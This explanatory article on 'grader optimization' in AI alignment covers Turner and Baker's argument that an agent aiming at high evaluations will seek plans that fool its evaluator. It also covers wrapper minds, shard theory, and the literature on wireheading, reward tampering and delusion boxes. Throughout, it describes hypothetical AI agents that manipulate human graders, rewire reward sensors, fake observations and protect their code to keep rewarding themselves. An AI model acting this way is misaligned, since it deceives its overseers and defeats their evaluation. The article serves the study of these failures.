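# Grader Optimization: Agents That Exploit Their Own Evaluator

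## Plans, graders and fixed goals: the background

Grader optimization is a term from AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. It describes an agent whose main or only aim is to get a high score from a procedure that evaluates its plans. Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Garrett Baker set out the idea under this name in an essay in late 2022. They argued that such an agent has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator, and that designers should aim for a different kind of agent. Their essay appeared a few months into a dispute about whether advanced AI systems will have a single fixed goal at all. Most of the discussion took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where alignment researchers publish and comment. The participants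 use words such as "plan", "goal" and "reward" in much narrower senses than usual.

### An AI that makes diamonds

Turner and Baker's recurring example is an AI whose job is to make an enormous number of diamonds. The goal is deliberately dull. Hardly anyone disagrees about what a diamond is, so the example avoids the vagueness of human values and disagreements about what a good life is.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the AI could carry out, such as buying a high-pressure press, loading it with graphite and running it for a year. To choose between plans, the AI has to predict the results of each, using its *world model*. For the press plan, the world model might predict 600 diamonds, a large electricity bill and a worn-out press, but it does not evaluate how good or bad these results are.

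A *grader* is a procedure that takes a plan or an outcome and returns a score. The simplest diamond grader counts the diamonds in the predicted outcome. A grader can also sit outside the AI, like a committee of gemmologists who read every plan and mark it out of ten. It can even be hypothetical. One of Turner's examples is the mark Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking it over for a while, which an AI could try to predict although Einstein is dead. The *actor* is the part of the system that proposes plans for the grader to score.

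A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since the AI seldom knows which outcome a plan will lead to, the usual rule is to weight each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results:

expected utility of plan p = sum over outcomes o of P(o given p) × U(o)

Suppose utility is the number of diamonds. A mine with an even chance of yielding 1,000 diamonds or none has an expected utility of 500, so a press that is certain to yield 600 scores higher. The world model supplies the probabilities and the utility function supplies the values, so together they form a purely mathematical grader.

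*Argmax* means choosing the highest-scoring option in a set. Argmax over three plans requires comparing only three scores, but argmax over every possible plan can require comparing vastly more. An AI with ten available actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ plans to consider, and each further step multiplies that number by ten. Real machines don't search this way, but theorists often use exhaustive search as an idealization of what a very capable agent does. The best-known example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that picks the best of all its possible courses of action.

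Turner and Baker split the designer's job into outer and inner alignment. *Outer alignment* means finding a sufficiently good grader, and *inner alignment* means training the actor to propose plans that this grader rates as highly as possible. For the diamond AI, outer alignment would require a grader that gives its highest scores to plans that really yield diamonds, and inner alignment would require an actor that aims for those scores. Other writers often use the terms more broadly, for whether the training objective captures what the designers want and whether the trained model has adopted that objective as its own. In Turner and Baker's narrower sense, an inner-aligned actor has, by definition, the grader's score as its aim.

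A system built around that aim is a *grader-optimizer*. An agent can use a grader while planning without being one. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun has graded five plans, but their goal is a good day. This person would be a grader-optimizer in Turner and Baker's sense only if their sole goal in life were to find and execute the plan that they would evaluate as the most fun.

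The definition also doesn't require the agent to break into the grader and change the score. Turner and Baker have in mind an actor that searches for the plan p with the highest value of Grader(p) and leaves the grader unchanged. The search can still find an *adversarial input*, a plan or other input that gets a high score because it exploits an error in the grader. If the gemmologists work from photographs, a plan to fill a warehouse with well-cut glass might get a high score.

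Errors in a grader can mislead even a chooser who isn't trying to exploit them. Someone who ranks options by imperfect estimates and picks the top one should expect it to turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average, because options with overly high estimates tend to rank near the top. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse, in their paper of that title.

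### Being scored and wanting a score

Graders appear both in the training of AI systems and in their planning, which causes much of the confusion in the debate. How people score a model during training is a separate question from what the trained model is trying to achieve.

Reinforcement learning is a common way of training AI systems. The model acts, some procedure computes a number called the *reward*, and the training algorithm uses that number to adjust the model's parameters, the internal values that determine how it responds to a situation. Roughly, whatever the model did before a high reward becomes more likely in similar situations. For example, a supervisor might press a button worth +1 each time a robot wandering around a room touches a diamond. The training algorithm receives the number and changes the robot, but the robot itself may have no information about the button.

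After enough button presses, the robot reliably heads for diamonds, but its goal could be diamonds, anything small that glitters, the supervisor's approval, or the reward. If diamonds were the only glittering things in the room, and touching one always pleased the supervisor and earned a press, each of these goals would have led to the same behaviour and the same reward. Telling them apart requires a situation in which they lead to different actions. A glass bead on the floor would show whether the robot goes for diamonds in particular or anything small that glitters. To test whether it is after the reward, one could offer it a choice between a diamond without a button press and a button press without a diamond. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably goes for the reward in choices of this second kind.

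So training a model with a grader doesn't necessarily make it a grader-optimizer. A program can also be a grader-optimizer without any training or reward. For example, an engineer could write a program by hand that searches for the plan that scores highest on a fixed test.

Turner and Baker define grader optimization by the agent's motive. A designer who grades a robot's behaviour to decide its reward is not doing grader optimization, and the robot is doing it only if it has come to plan for the sake of the grade. People in the debate disagree about which motives training tends to produce.

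### Wrapper minds and shards

The vocabulary used in the argument about fixed goals comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, whose *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022) describes a set of assumptions the writer kept finding in work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. On these assumptions, an AGI has a single terminal goal, something it wants for its own sake. The goal is a fixed part of the AI's structure, and the AI's internal workings, left to themselves, will never modify it. The outermost loop of the AI's thinking optimizes for that goal, or at least the AI behaves as though it does. This loop determines which of the AI's abilities are used and how, but nothing that happens inside those abilities can alter the goal.

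A second post, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022), named agents with this structure *wrapper minds*. In a wrapper mind, a fixed, unrevisable goal directs all the other capacities. The goal is called a wrapper because it surrounds the abilities the agent uses to pursue it. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might also play chess well. It wins because of its chess routine, since "maximize paperclips" contains no advice about chess. The wrapper only determines when a game of chess is worth playing.

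A diamond-making wrapper mind might be superb at geology, engineering and bargaining, and it would use these skills wherever they produced the most diamonds. If it then learned from chemistry that its original notion of "diamond" was muddled, it would fully understand this and still keep pursuing the muddled notion.

The definition requires that the goal can't change, but the goal can be simple or complex. The first of the two posts uses "goal", "utility function" and "preference ordering" more or less interchangeably, and leaves aside the much-discussed question of whether an AGI's preferences must be consistent with one another. According to nostalgebraist, humans are not wrapper minds, because their goals often change over time and they often welcome the change.

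The terms "wrapper mind" and "grader-optimizer" are easy to confuse, but they describe different features of an agent. "Wrapper mind" concerns the place of the goal in the agent and whether anything can revise it, while "grader-optimizer" concerns what the agent is trying to achieve. Turner came close to conflating them in a comment under nostalgebraist's second post, where he pictured wrapper minds as grader-optimizers that maximize a utility function over all possible histories of the universe. An AI could seek high marks from the gemmologists this year and lose interest in them next year, which would make it a grader-optimizer for now but not a wrapper mind. An AI with an unalterable desire for diamonds out in the world is a wrapper mind, and whether it must also be a grader-optimizer depends on how it chooses its plans.

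Turner's alternative picture of motivation comes from shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and not in others. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile activating a person's reward centre. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend, and the person develops a pull towards friendship that operates in similar situations. The Alignment Forum's page on *shard theory* extends the idea from brains to artificial neural networks. The robot in the room could have a shard that steers it towards any diamond within reach but has no effect while it recharges its battery. Turner calls such influences an agent's values. A *values-executor* is an agent whose values influence its choices directly and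 which does not aim for a high evaluation.

### The debate in 2022

Both of nostalgebraist's posts date from June 2022, the second from 17 June. In the first, nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect the wrapper structure to emerge from training, and in the second urged people to try very hard not to create wrapper minds. Nostalgebraist described the second post as more poetic than argumentative.

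Turner and Baker's essay, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, followed towards the end of the year. Turner then asked several readers what they had taken from it, concluded that he had failed to get his points across to many of them, and explained them again in an essay he wrote alone, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. These two essays deal mainly with grader-optimizers. Turner's follow-up to both, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), deals mainly with agents whose values act on their choices directly. A note dated 26 December 2022 in the first essay clarifies that "grader optimization" refers only to cases where the grader's output is the main or only quantity that the actor optimizes, not to all optimization that includes a grader.

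Also in December 2022, Thane Ruthenis published *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a reply to the critics of the fixed-goal picture. Ruthenis granted that shard theory seems to describe a real stage in how an agent's values form, but argued that training in sufficiently varied environments pushes agents toward the wrapper structure, even if few fully reach it. Turner and others disputed this in the comments.

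## The case that an agent aiming at high grades will fool its grader

Turner and Baker argue that a sufficiently intelligent grader-optimizer will fail at the job its designers had in mind, whatever the job is. If a diamond AI cares only about the scores that its plans receive from a diamond grader, they expect it to stop making diamonds once it can find something that scores higher. Their essay doesn't number its steps, but the reasoning comes to this:

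1. The actor's only final aim is to find and carry out the plan p with the highest value of Grader(p).
2. The grader makes mistakes. It gives some plans far higher scores than the designers would if they knew everything that would follow.
3. The set of possible plans is so large and varied that some of these overrated plans outscore every honest plan.
4. A sufficiently intelligent actor can find such plans, because it can work out how the grader arrives at its scores.
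5. Nothing in the actor's aim counts against a plan for exploiting a mistake.

Conclusion: a sufficiently intelligent actor will choose a plan that exploits a mistake in the grader over one that does what the designers wanted.

Step 1 only restates what a grader-optimizer is, and step 5 follows from it. Step 3 matters most, because the conclusion requires a grader that is wildly wrong about at least a few plans, not just an imperfect one. Suppose the best honest plan would yield a million diamonds and the grader's scores are never off by more than 5%. The honest plan then scores at least 950,000, so the top-scoring plan must really yield more than 900,000. Turner and Baker think any grader will be wildly wrong about some plans in the real world, where a great deal can happen and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

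Honest plans for making diamonds often score well, so a weak actor will propose them and look just like an AI that wants diamonds. But the actor values diamonds only as a means to a high score, so it will drop them for anything that scores better, even if it has nothing against them.

Turner and Baker apply the same argument to argmax over all possible plans. Here the argument needs only steps 2 and 3, because an exhaustive search reaches the grader's worst mistakes even if the program has no motive and no understanding of the grader. The essay calls this the optimizer's curse at maximum strength and contrasts it with the everyday version. Someone choosing between three research projects might pass over the best one because they were grumpy when they thought about it, and the result would be a month of less useful work. When the search covers every possible plan, the largest error anywhere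 in the grader can decide the outcome.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

The essay illustrates the argument with a parable about a mother whose son has been goofing off at school and getting into trouble. She has two unrealistic ways of changing what he cares about. She can make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, which produces *evaluation-child*. Or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well, which produces *value-child*.

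Each morning, evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to grade possible plans for the day. The model predicts each plan's consequences and adds a mark for hard work to a mark for good behaviour. He follows the plan with the highest total. Value-child discards a plan if he predicts that he wouldn't work hard under it.

While the mother is smarter than her son, value-child and evaluation-child both study and behave, and she relaxes. They first differ when evaluation-child gets a bit smarter and understands her better. She has a crush on his gym teacher, and without noticing it she thinks a little better of plans that keep her son near the teacher. Evaluation-child's model of her has the same bias. So while value-child keeps working, evaluation-child puts slightly less effort into work and spends slightly more time around the gym, and he may not know why.

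When evaluation-child is much smarter, he looks for such biases on purpose. He writes out his mother's way of evaluating plans as if it were a computer program and finds bugs in it. Perhaps his model of her usually returns an 8 or a 9, but returns ten million if he covers an unused blackboard with strange runes and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left. A superintelligent evaluation-child could recite an argument so persuasive that the model would return the largest number it could represent, regardless of his schoolwork.

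How much the two children's behaviour differs depends on how much evaluation-child knows about his mother's mistakes, so there is no single level of intelligence at which they diverge. Their behaviour differs slightly once he has picked up one of her biases, and completely once he can analyse her as a mechanism. As with the robot in the room of diamonds, nobody could tell which child they had by watching him while he was young. Later on, evaluation-child would not report that anything had gone wrong, because he has always wanted high marks from his model of his mother and keeps getting better at obtaining them.

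Turner and Baker claim that a superintelligent value-child has no reason to look for blackboard runes, although several commenters doubted that such a mind could exist or would escape the problem. Turner and Baker don't promise that he would be safe, because his values could be the wrong ones, and the values of a superintelligent agent matter a great deal.

### Three graders for diamonds

If the mother's judgement is the weak point, designers could try to build a better judge. Turner and Baker consider three graders for the diamond AI, and for each one they describe a plan that would defeat it if the AI searched over all possible plans.

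The most elaborate grader is a group of "amplified" humans, people whose capacity to think has been extended far beyond normal limits. They spend 5,000 years considering how many diamonds a plan would produce over the next 100 years, and the number they write down becomes the plan's expected utility. But people can be manipulated, and the available plans include extremely long sequences of actions. Turner and Baker argue that at least one of these sequences would impair the minds of everyone who studied it, causing them to stop early and write down a huge number.

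Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, replied that a sensible evaluator would spend the first 4,999 years slowly and carefully upgrading themselves and their AI helpers before reading the plan. If looking at the plan still seemed unsafe after that, they would return an error code. Turner answered that they would get hacked unless the whole procedure amounted to a perfectly robust function from plans to grades. Dai's policy does protect the evaluators from any plan they refuse to read. But they have to read some plans eventually to get any diamonds, and whether those plans hack them depends on whether the upgrades were good enough.

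A simpler grader uses no judges. A model predicts the state of the world 100 years after the plan, and a mathematical function measures how much diamond crystal exists then. The AI might find it easiest to arrange a temporary glut of diamonds for the day of the measurement. It might choose a plan for which the model's predictions are badly wrong. Or the function might define diamond incorrectly and give its highest value to something nobody had thought of. The temporary glut is hardly a trick, since the grader correctly measures what the designers specified, but they specified the wrong thing. In the other two cases, the score doesn't match the amount of diamond that would exist.

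The remaining grader uses a learned concept of diamond, like a person's, instead of a mathematical definition. The AI has a diamond shard that responds more strongly the more diamonds the AI expects to possess, and the strength of the response is the plan's score. A search over all plans would find whatever objects activate the concept most strongly, and those need not be diamonds. The failure comes from searching every possible plan for the highest score. Turner can't be attributing it to the quality of the concept alone, because this grader is a shard, which is what Turner would like an agent's values to be made of.

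Designers might add an alarm that gives the lowest possible score to any suspicious plan, such as one that begins with writing the code for a superintelligence. Turner and Baker reply that building such an alarm is equivalent to adequately specifying the utility function for all possible plans, which was the original problem. The alarm is part of the grader, and the agent's search will also cover plans that don't set it off.

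### How sure Turner is that graders will fail

Turner was about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against actors of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident that they won't do so even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. He cites no experiment or calculation for these estimates.

Turner denies that judging a plan is easier than thinking of one when the planner knows how the grader works and is trying to mislead the grader. This counts against the hope that a modest grader could keep a more inventive actor honest. Suppose one person grades plans by the number of diamonds they would produce, and an equally intelligent person wants only a high grade. The planner's best proposal probably isn't a purely honest plan for making diamonds. Turner also doesn't see why making both of them more intelligent at the same pace would help, since the planner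 would get better at understanding the grader's method and finding its weak points.

He grants that a secure grader is logically possible, since some functions give their highest score to a plan that people really want, and there might be utility functions that even AIXI could safely maximize. But he thinks that nobody will find such functions and that designers shouldn't look for them.

### Parts that work against each other

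The advice not to look rests partly on the *non-adversarial principle*, which Turner and Baker take from Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers alignment. According to the principle, designers should not build a computation that is trying to hurt them, even if they expect to contain it. Even if the containment works, they have wasted computing power. Arbital compares this to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator added to cool the toast, which nobody would build.

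In Turner and Baker's view, a grader-optimizer's actor searches for mistakes in the grader, while the designers try to remove them first. The actor doesn't want diamonds for their own sake, but the designers hope this contest will produce them. Turner compares this to creating a superintelligent sociopath who cares only about making toasters, then arranging the world so that it can make toasters only by making diamonds. Such an arrangement might exist, but he finds it much more sensible to build something that cares about diamonds.

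Turner makes the same complaint about argmax. If he ran argmax over his own evaluations of plans, he would have to consider the most frightening and manipulative ideas anyone could design against him, and avoid rating any of them unusually high. An agent that can reflect on what to think about would avoid those ideas. Dai had raised the opposite worry, that an AI that doesn't at least approximate argmax would lose a fair competition against one that does. Turner thought the argmax agent would be at a disadvantage, because it has to spend effort protecting its utility function from its own search.

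Dai also pointed to a case in which people cope with adversarial plans. Funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, read many grant proposals, some of them perhaps written to mislead. The funders know about this danger and try to make their evaluations harder to fool, and nobody concludes that grant-making is doomed. Turner agreed that funders should do this, since the world already contains people who seek status and power. But he argued that someone designing a system from scratch to pursue effective altruism should not fill it with agents that aim for high evaluations from the funders.

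That answer works as design advice, since the non-adversarial principle is a reason to prefer a system without internal opponents if one is available. But the principle doesn't establish that a well-defended grader must be fooled, and the grant-making example suggests that such a grader can at least be useful against opponents of roughly human ability.

### Why simple goals don't help

Turner and Baker argue that a superintelligent actor searching a large space of real-world plans would exploit its grader every time, even for tasks such as producing diamonds, petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry or playing tic-tac-toe. If graders failed because human values are complicated, a simple task should allow a robust grader. They conclude that grader optimization poses a large difficulty whatever the goal is, and that the difficulty therefore comes from the method.

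This claim depends on an open-ended setting as much as on the actor's motive, as tic-tac-toe shows. A game on paper has at most 9! = 362,880 possible sequences of moves, and a short program can judge each one correctly, so an actor that can only write noughts and crosses in a grid cannot fool it. The actor would have an opportunity to fool the grader if it could act in the world at large and the grader had to judge from a camera or a prediction whether a game took place and who won. The simple goals on the list all share this open-ended setting.

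Turner defends the claim with another thought experiment, in which one person is fanatical about pink diamonds and another about white ones. He expects that superintelligent versions of both would make diamonds, but that a superintelligent AI whose goal was high evaluations of diamond plans would make none. He therefore thinks it is misleading to call the evaluations a slightly inaccurate stand-in for diamonds, as pink diamonds might be for white ones. Readers who doubt the original argument will probably doubt his prediction about the AI too, so the comparison clarifies his position more than it supports it.

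### Tampering with a grader and fooling it

Much of the earlier work on agents that cheat their own evaluation concerns a different kind of cheating. An agent might seize a grader's physical output, for example by rewiring a diamond counter to display a million. It might instead find a plan that fools a grader with no physical parts to rewire, one that is only a function assigning each plan a grade, such as the grade Einstein would have given it. Or it might fool a module in its own head, like a person who wants to feel that they have a good plan and doesn't mind whether it is good.

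Researchers call seizing control of the grader's output *reward tampering* or *wireheading*. The second name recalls experiments from the 1950s in which rats could stimulate their own brains through electrodes. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a generally intelligent reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to shortcut the sensor that delivers its reward. The agent could alter the program that computes the reward, manipulate the people who give feedback, or glue a picture of the finished task in front of its camera.

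*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that better instructions may not remove the incentive. It analyses an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Suppose people give the agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world has pleased them. The agent might conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute this, because the reward arrives whenever they are pleased. It would then have a reason to take control of the reward.

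Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask which kinds of agent would cheat in this way if they had an easy opportunity. They start with an agent modelled on AIXI and place a *delusion box* between its senses and the environment. The environment produces an observation, the box transforms it, and the agent receives only the result:

observation received = d(action, observation from the environment)

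The agent chooses the program d as part of its action. At first the program passes everything on unchanged.

An agent that maximizes reward will program the box to show the maximum reward at every step. Ring and Orseau work out how confident the agent must be that the box exists before it does this. Let P be that confidence, and let r be the reward the agent expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's expected reward is at least P if it uses the box and at most P × r + (1 − P) if it doesn't, where the second term allows for a perfect reward if there is no box. So the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For r = 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

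The result doesn't depend on rewards. If the agent's goal is to observe a certain outcome, it programs the box to show that outcome. If its goal is to predict its next observation correctly, it has the box produce a predictable sequence. Of the four kinds of agent in the paper, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it can't learn about the environment from a signal it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments, not as formal theorems.

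They then let the environment alter the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. Under reasonable conditions, the reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. It can give itself a perfect reward for as long as its code stays intact, so it only has to protect its code.

#### Remedies for tampering

Daniel Dewey proposed a remedy, the *observation-utility agent*. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, explains it by picturing the utility calculation as a box. An agent that predicts the box's output and tries to maximize it will modify the box. Dewey's agent instead evaluates possible futures with its current box. Suppose the diamond AI considers rewiring its counter. An agent that maximizes the counter's future reading predicts a reading of a million and rewires it. An observation-utility agent applies its current way of counting to the predicted future,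 finds no diamonds, and scores the plan zero.

Tom Everitt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agents that can rewrite their own goals. An agent has no reason to swap its goal for an easier one if it foresees the effects of the swap and judges them by its current goal.

Dewey extended his proposal to agents that are unsure of their utility function and learn about it from experience. *Value learners & wireheading* explains why such an agent can't wirehead in the traditional way by steering itself to learn something convenient. Its utility function changes according to an abstract rule about what counts as evidence, and the agent has no physical part to tamper with. Everitt and Hutter also have their agent treat reward as evidence about its utility function, and they constrain its actions to remove the incentive to wirehead.

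The delusion box exposes a gap in the simplest version of Dewey's remedy. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent already applies a fixed utility function directly to possible futures, but the function takes the agent's observations as input, and the agent can fake them. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, recommends calculating utility from the agent's model of the environment instead. An agent that values the diamonds in its modelled world gains nothing by showing itself a film of diamonds. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading, such as someone shooting themselves after mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

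#### Why the remedies don't help evaluation-child

Evaluation-child already does what Dewey recommends. He evaluates each possible future with his current model of his mother, and this leads him to the runes on the blackboard without any tampering with her or her grading. As Turner points out in discussing Dewey's proposal, putting the grader inside the agent removes the reason to break it, but an agent that aims at high scores still has a reason to find plans that the intact grader misjudges. Hibbard's need for an accurate model is also more pressing here than in the hair dryer case, because an actor seeking high scores would be drawn to the plans that the model overrates.

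Turner's second essay ends with a quiz that illustrates how someone can fool a module in their own head. A man called Bill finds his workshop windows shattered and his diamonds gone. He thinks of calling the police, then spends a few more seconds looking for other ideas, because he has tended to lose diamonds when he jumped at his first idea. In another version, Bill has only ever wanted to believe that he has acquired real diamonds. As a child he would imagine going to school and also having tons of diamonds, which fooled him for a while, and as he gets older he studies neuroscience to delude himself better.

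The quiz is to decide whether each Bill is a grader-optimizer. By Turner's definition, only the Bill who wants the belief is one, although the Bill who wants his diamonds back also evaluates his options as he goes along. Dewey's remedy would not help the Bill who wants the belief, because his current evaluator gives a good rating to a future in which he is thoroughly deluded.

#### An objection from the comments

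One commenter complained that the first essay equivocates between two kinds of grader. If the grader is part of the real world, the actor can affect it, and an actor with more freedom to act has more ways to manipulate it. If the grader only compares plans in the agent's head, a plan might still fool it. But the commenter saw no reason why fooling it should be easier in an open-ended setting, or why the plans that fool it should involve dangerous actions.

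Turner replied that this was a misunderstanding and that none of the essay's arguments require a grader that the actor can physically manipulate. He promised to edit the text to make this clearer. He did see a connection with open-ended settings, because more can happen in them and the number of plans is exponentially larger. He wrote that it is probably far harder to construct a position in the computer game Dota 2 that manipulates a judge's emotions than a real situation that plays on the judge's particular insecurities and memories.

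His reply didn't explain why the plans would be dangerous, since a boy who tilts his head at a blackboard is useless but harmless. The essay does address danger in a note to the parable, where evaluation-child realizes that he could build a superintelligent AI and tell it to persuade his model of his mother. Turner and Baker argue that if this takes fewer actions than persuading the model himself, far more of the top-scoring plans will involve building the AI.

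The argument relies on counting plans. Suppose each plan has twenty steps, with ten possible actions at each step. If persuading the model directly requires fifteen particular actions, the other five steps are free, so there are 10⁵ such plans. If building and briefing the AI requires ten particular actions, the other ten steps are free, so there are 10¹⁰. A child who picked at random among the top-scoring plans would therefore almost certainly build the AI, after which everyone dies in Turner and Baker's story.

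Counting plans in the same way could equally favour a harmless trick. If three runes and a tilt of the head were enough for the maximum score, plans containing them would vastly outnumber plans that build an AI. The 2022 argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a grader-optimizer won't do its job than to the claim that it will cause a catastrophe. Whether it causes a catastrophe depends on which ways of fooling the grader are shortest.

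### A grader that accepts one plan

A reader told Turner privately that the argument proved too much. Imagine a grader that gives a score of 1 to the plan of sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exactly specified way, and 0 to every other plan in the universe. In symbols, with p* for the approved plan:

Grader(p) = 1 if p = p*, and 0 otherwise

An argmax agent with this grader will sit down and chew gum as specified. It searches all possible plans, but there is no adversarial input for it to find.

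Turner accepted the counterexample and said that Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had pointed out something similar a few months earlier. The grader in the counterexample is a *whitelist*, a list of approved options. It exercises no judgement, so a clever plan can't mislead it. Its designers have also done all the planning.

Turner then narrowed his claim to what he called his current guess, that nobody knows how to design an argmax agent that chooses among plans for acting in reality and picks one that does what the designers wanted but that they could not have specified themselves. His examples were picking five flowers and making ten diamonds. People know what it means to pick five flowers, but he argued that an AI that aims for their verdict that it has done so can obtain that verdict through plans that have nothing to do with flowers.

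The first essay said that an actor will search for adversarial inputs to its grader whatever the grading rule is. The revised claim is about what designers currently know how to build, so a single working design would refute it. It also depends on being restricted to plans for acting in reality. For example, a grader could accept any two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is a given 300-digit number. The designers may not know the two numbers, so they couldn't have put the answer on a whitelist. Yet no wrong answer can fool the grader, because it only has to multiply the numbers, not predict what would happen in the world.

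## The case for values that act directly on choices

If no grader can reliably rate every plan that a clever AI might think of, how could anyone build one that makes lots of diamonds? Turner's answer is to build an AI that doesn't need such a grader. It would care about diamonds and use its judgement of plans only as a means of getting them. He makes three claims about the values of an agent like this:

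1. The values don't have to work correctly in every situation.
2. The values direct the agent's search for plans, and the search isn't an attempt to get a strong response out of them.
3. An agent that can think about its own thinking will avoid thoughts that it expects to mislead its values.

Turner argues that good behaviour is easy to describe as the result of caring about the right things, but very hard to describe as the result of wanting high scores from a grader. He denies that he is assuming an aligned AI and then concluding that it behaves well.

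### What it takes to value candy

Since values in Turner's sense are shards, a student who values doing well at school is simply more likely, in many situations, to choose actions that lead to learning, good grades or the respect of classmates. Turner treats a person as a *policy*, a function from mental contexts to actions:

policy: mental context → action

Values are parts of the machinery that computes this function. He admits that a fixed list of actions is a simplification, since people also decide what to think about next.

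His main example is a person who values candy. Suppose this value includes three smaller influences:

- If candy is in the centre of the person's vision, they grab it.
- If their hunger is above 50, their sugar level is below 6 and the plan they are forming could get them candy, they make getting candy a subgoal.
- If they hear the word "candy" and their hunger is above 20, they salivate.

The numbers are only for illustration. Turner imagines a few thousand influences like these, built up by tens of thousands of rewarding experiences over a lifetime.

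If the rule about salivating is deleted, the person still grabs candy and makes plans to get it, so they still value it. The same holds if the rule stays but its hunger threshold drops from 20 to 14, or if the word that triggers it becomes "sweets". An argmax over all plans can go completely wrong because of one badly overrated plan. A missing candy rule only changes what the person does in situations where the rule would have applied, and it doesn't lead them to look for ways to exploit the gap.

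Some changes do matter. If flowers replaced candy in every rule, the person would eat flowers when hungry. So the concept of candy has to survive at least roughly, although two people can have slightly different concepts of it and both value it. The value also has to be active in enough situations, and the person has to get into those situations. Deleting the rule about subgoals would do more damage than deleting the one about salivating, since someone left with only the grabbing rule would take candy off the table but never go to a shop for it. The example shows that a value can tolerate many small changes, but not that it can tolerate most mistakes in training.

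Turner also considers a bad influence that is active only in a rare context. In his example, a man is kind and considerate except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this, then when he is elsewhere he will avoid the house and try to get rid of the tendency. Because his better values affect where he goes, they don't have to overcome the abusive tendency inside the house. But Charles Foster, who commented on Turner's essays, pointed out that an AI that acquires a good value in one situation won't necessarily apply it in another where its designers need it.

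### Why "maximize my candy value" is a type error

Turner thinks that "maximize my candy value", taken literally, is a type error, which in programming means applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a word. Maximizing requires a quantity, or at least a ranking. The candy value produces grabbing, subgoals and saliva, but it doesn't rank these outputs. He accepts that the complaint is pedantic if someone only means doing as well as possible by the things they care about.

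A neuroscientist could impose a numerical measure on the candy value, such as the firing rate of its output neurons, and search for whatever raises it the most. Turner expects the search to find something that activates the neurons without providing much candy. This would happen even with a person who sincerely cares about candy, and the complexity of human values is not the cause. Some alignment researchers hope to find the "True Name" of human values, a mathematical definition that would hold up however hard an AI optimized for it. Turner is fairly confident that his own brain contains no such definition.

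The type-error claim is less convincing for values that compare options. In Turner's rough code for a planning agent, the diamond value returns a number for each plan. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah took this as a sign that the agent was a grader-optimizer. Since values can produce scores, Turner's argument has to be that an agent can use these scores without making high scores its goal.

### Having fun and finding the most fun-seeming plan

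Turner's distinction between wanting to have fun and wanting the plan that one would rate as the most fun matters when a plan can mislead the person rating it. Suppose two people, one with each aim, rate plans identically. Both accurately rate a day at the beach 8 out of 10. Another plan consists of sitting in a car park all day, but its description is so persuasive that anyone who reads it to the end will rate the plan 10. A friend warns both people about this before they read it. The person who wants fun doesn't read the description, because they don't want to spend the day in a car park. The person who wants the highest-rated plan has a reason to read it, because being misled into giving the plan a 10 would fulfil their aim.

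A similar test is to offer each of them the plan they would rate highest out of all possible plans. The person who wants the rating should accept at once, while the person who wants fun might be curious but would be wary of evaluating the plan and carrying it out, because the worst rating errors are likely to be among the highest-rated plans.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that values diamonds. This value directs the AI's world model and planning ability toward getting diamonds, and no part of the AI is trying to make the value respond strongly. For that, the AI would need another value, directed at the response of its diamond value, which participants in the debate called a "diamond-shard-shard".

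Turner adds that an agent's values affect which plans occur to it, as well as how it judges them. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman have cared about different things for years, so they have learned different things and come up with different plans. Likewise, an AI rewarded for reaching diamonds should tend to think of plans about diamonds, while an AI rewarded for high scores from a diamond grader would be more likely to think of studying how the grader works. It is therefore misleading to picture the two AIs as differing only in how they judge plans.

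### Avoiding thoughts that would mislead it

An AI that cares about diamonds might still come across a plan that fools it. Turner thinks a sufficiently intelligent one would steer away from the worst of these plans, because it can choose what to think about. He argues that an agent's values influence whether it spends another five minutes on a problem, just as they influence whether it crosses a room. A *reflective* agent has a world model that includes its own mind, so it can predict where a line of thought will lead.

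For example, the diamond AI could spend the next hour looking for better ways to make diamonds. Or it could simulate hostile superintelligences in detail, one of which would convince it that running the simulation was a wonderful way to make diamonds. If the AI can predict this, it knows that the simulation would lead to few diamonds, so its diamond value favours looking for better methods. The AI can make this choice using a brief description of what the simulation would do to it, without running the simulation and having to resist the arguments.

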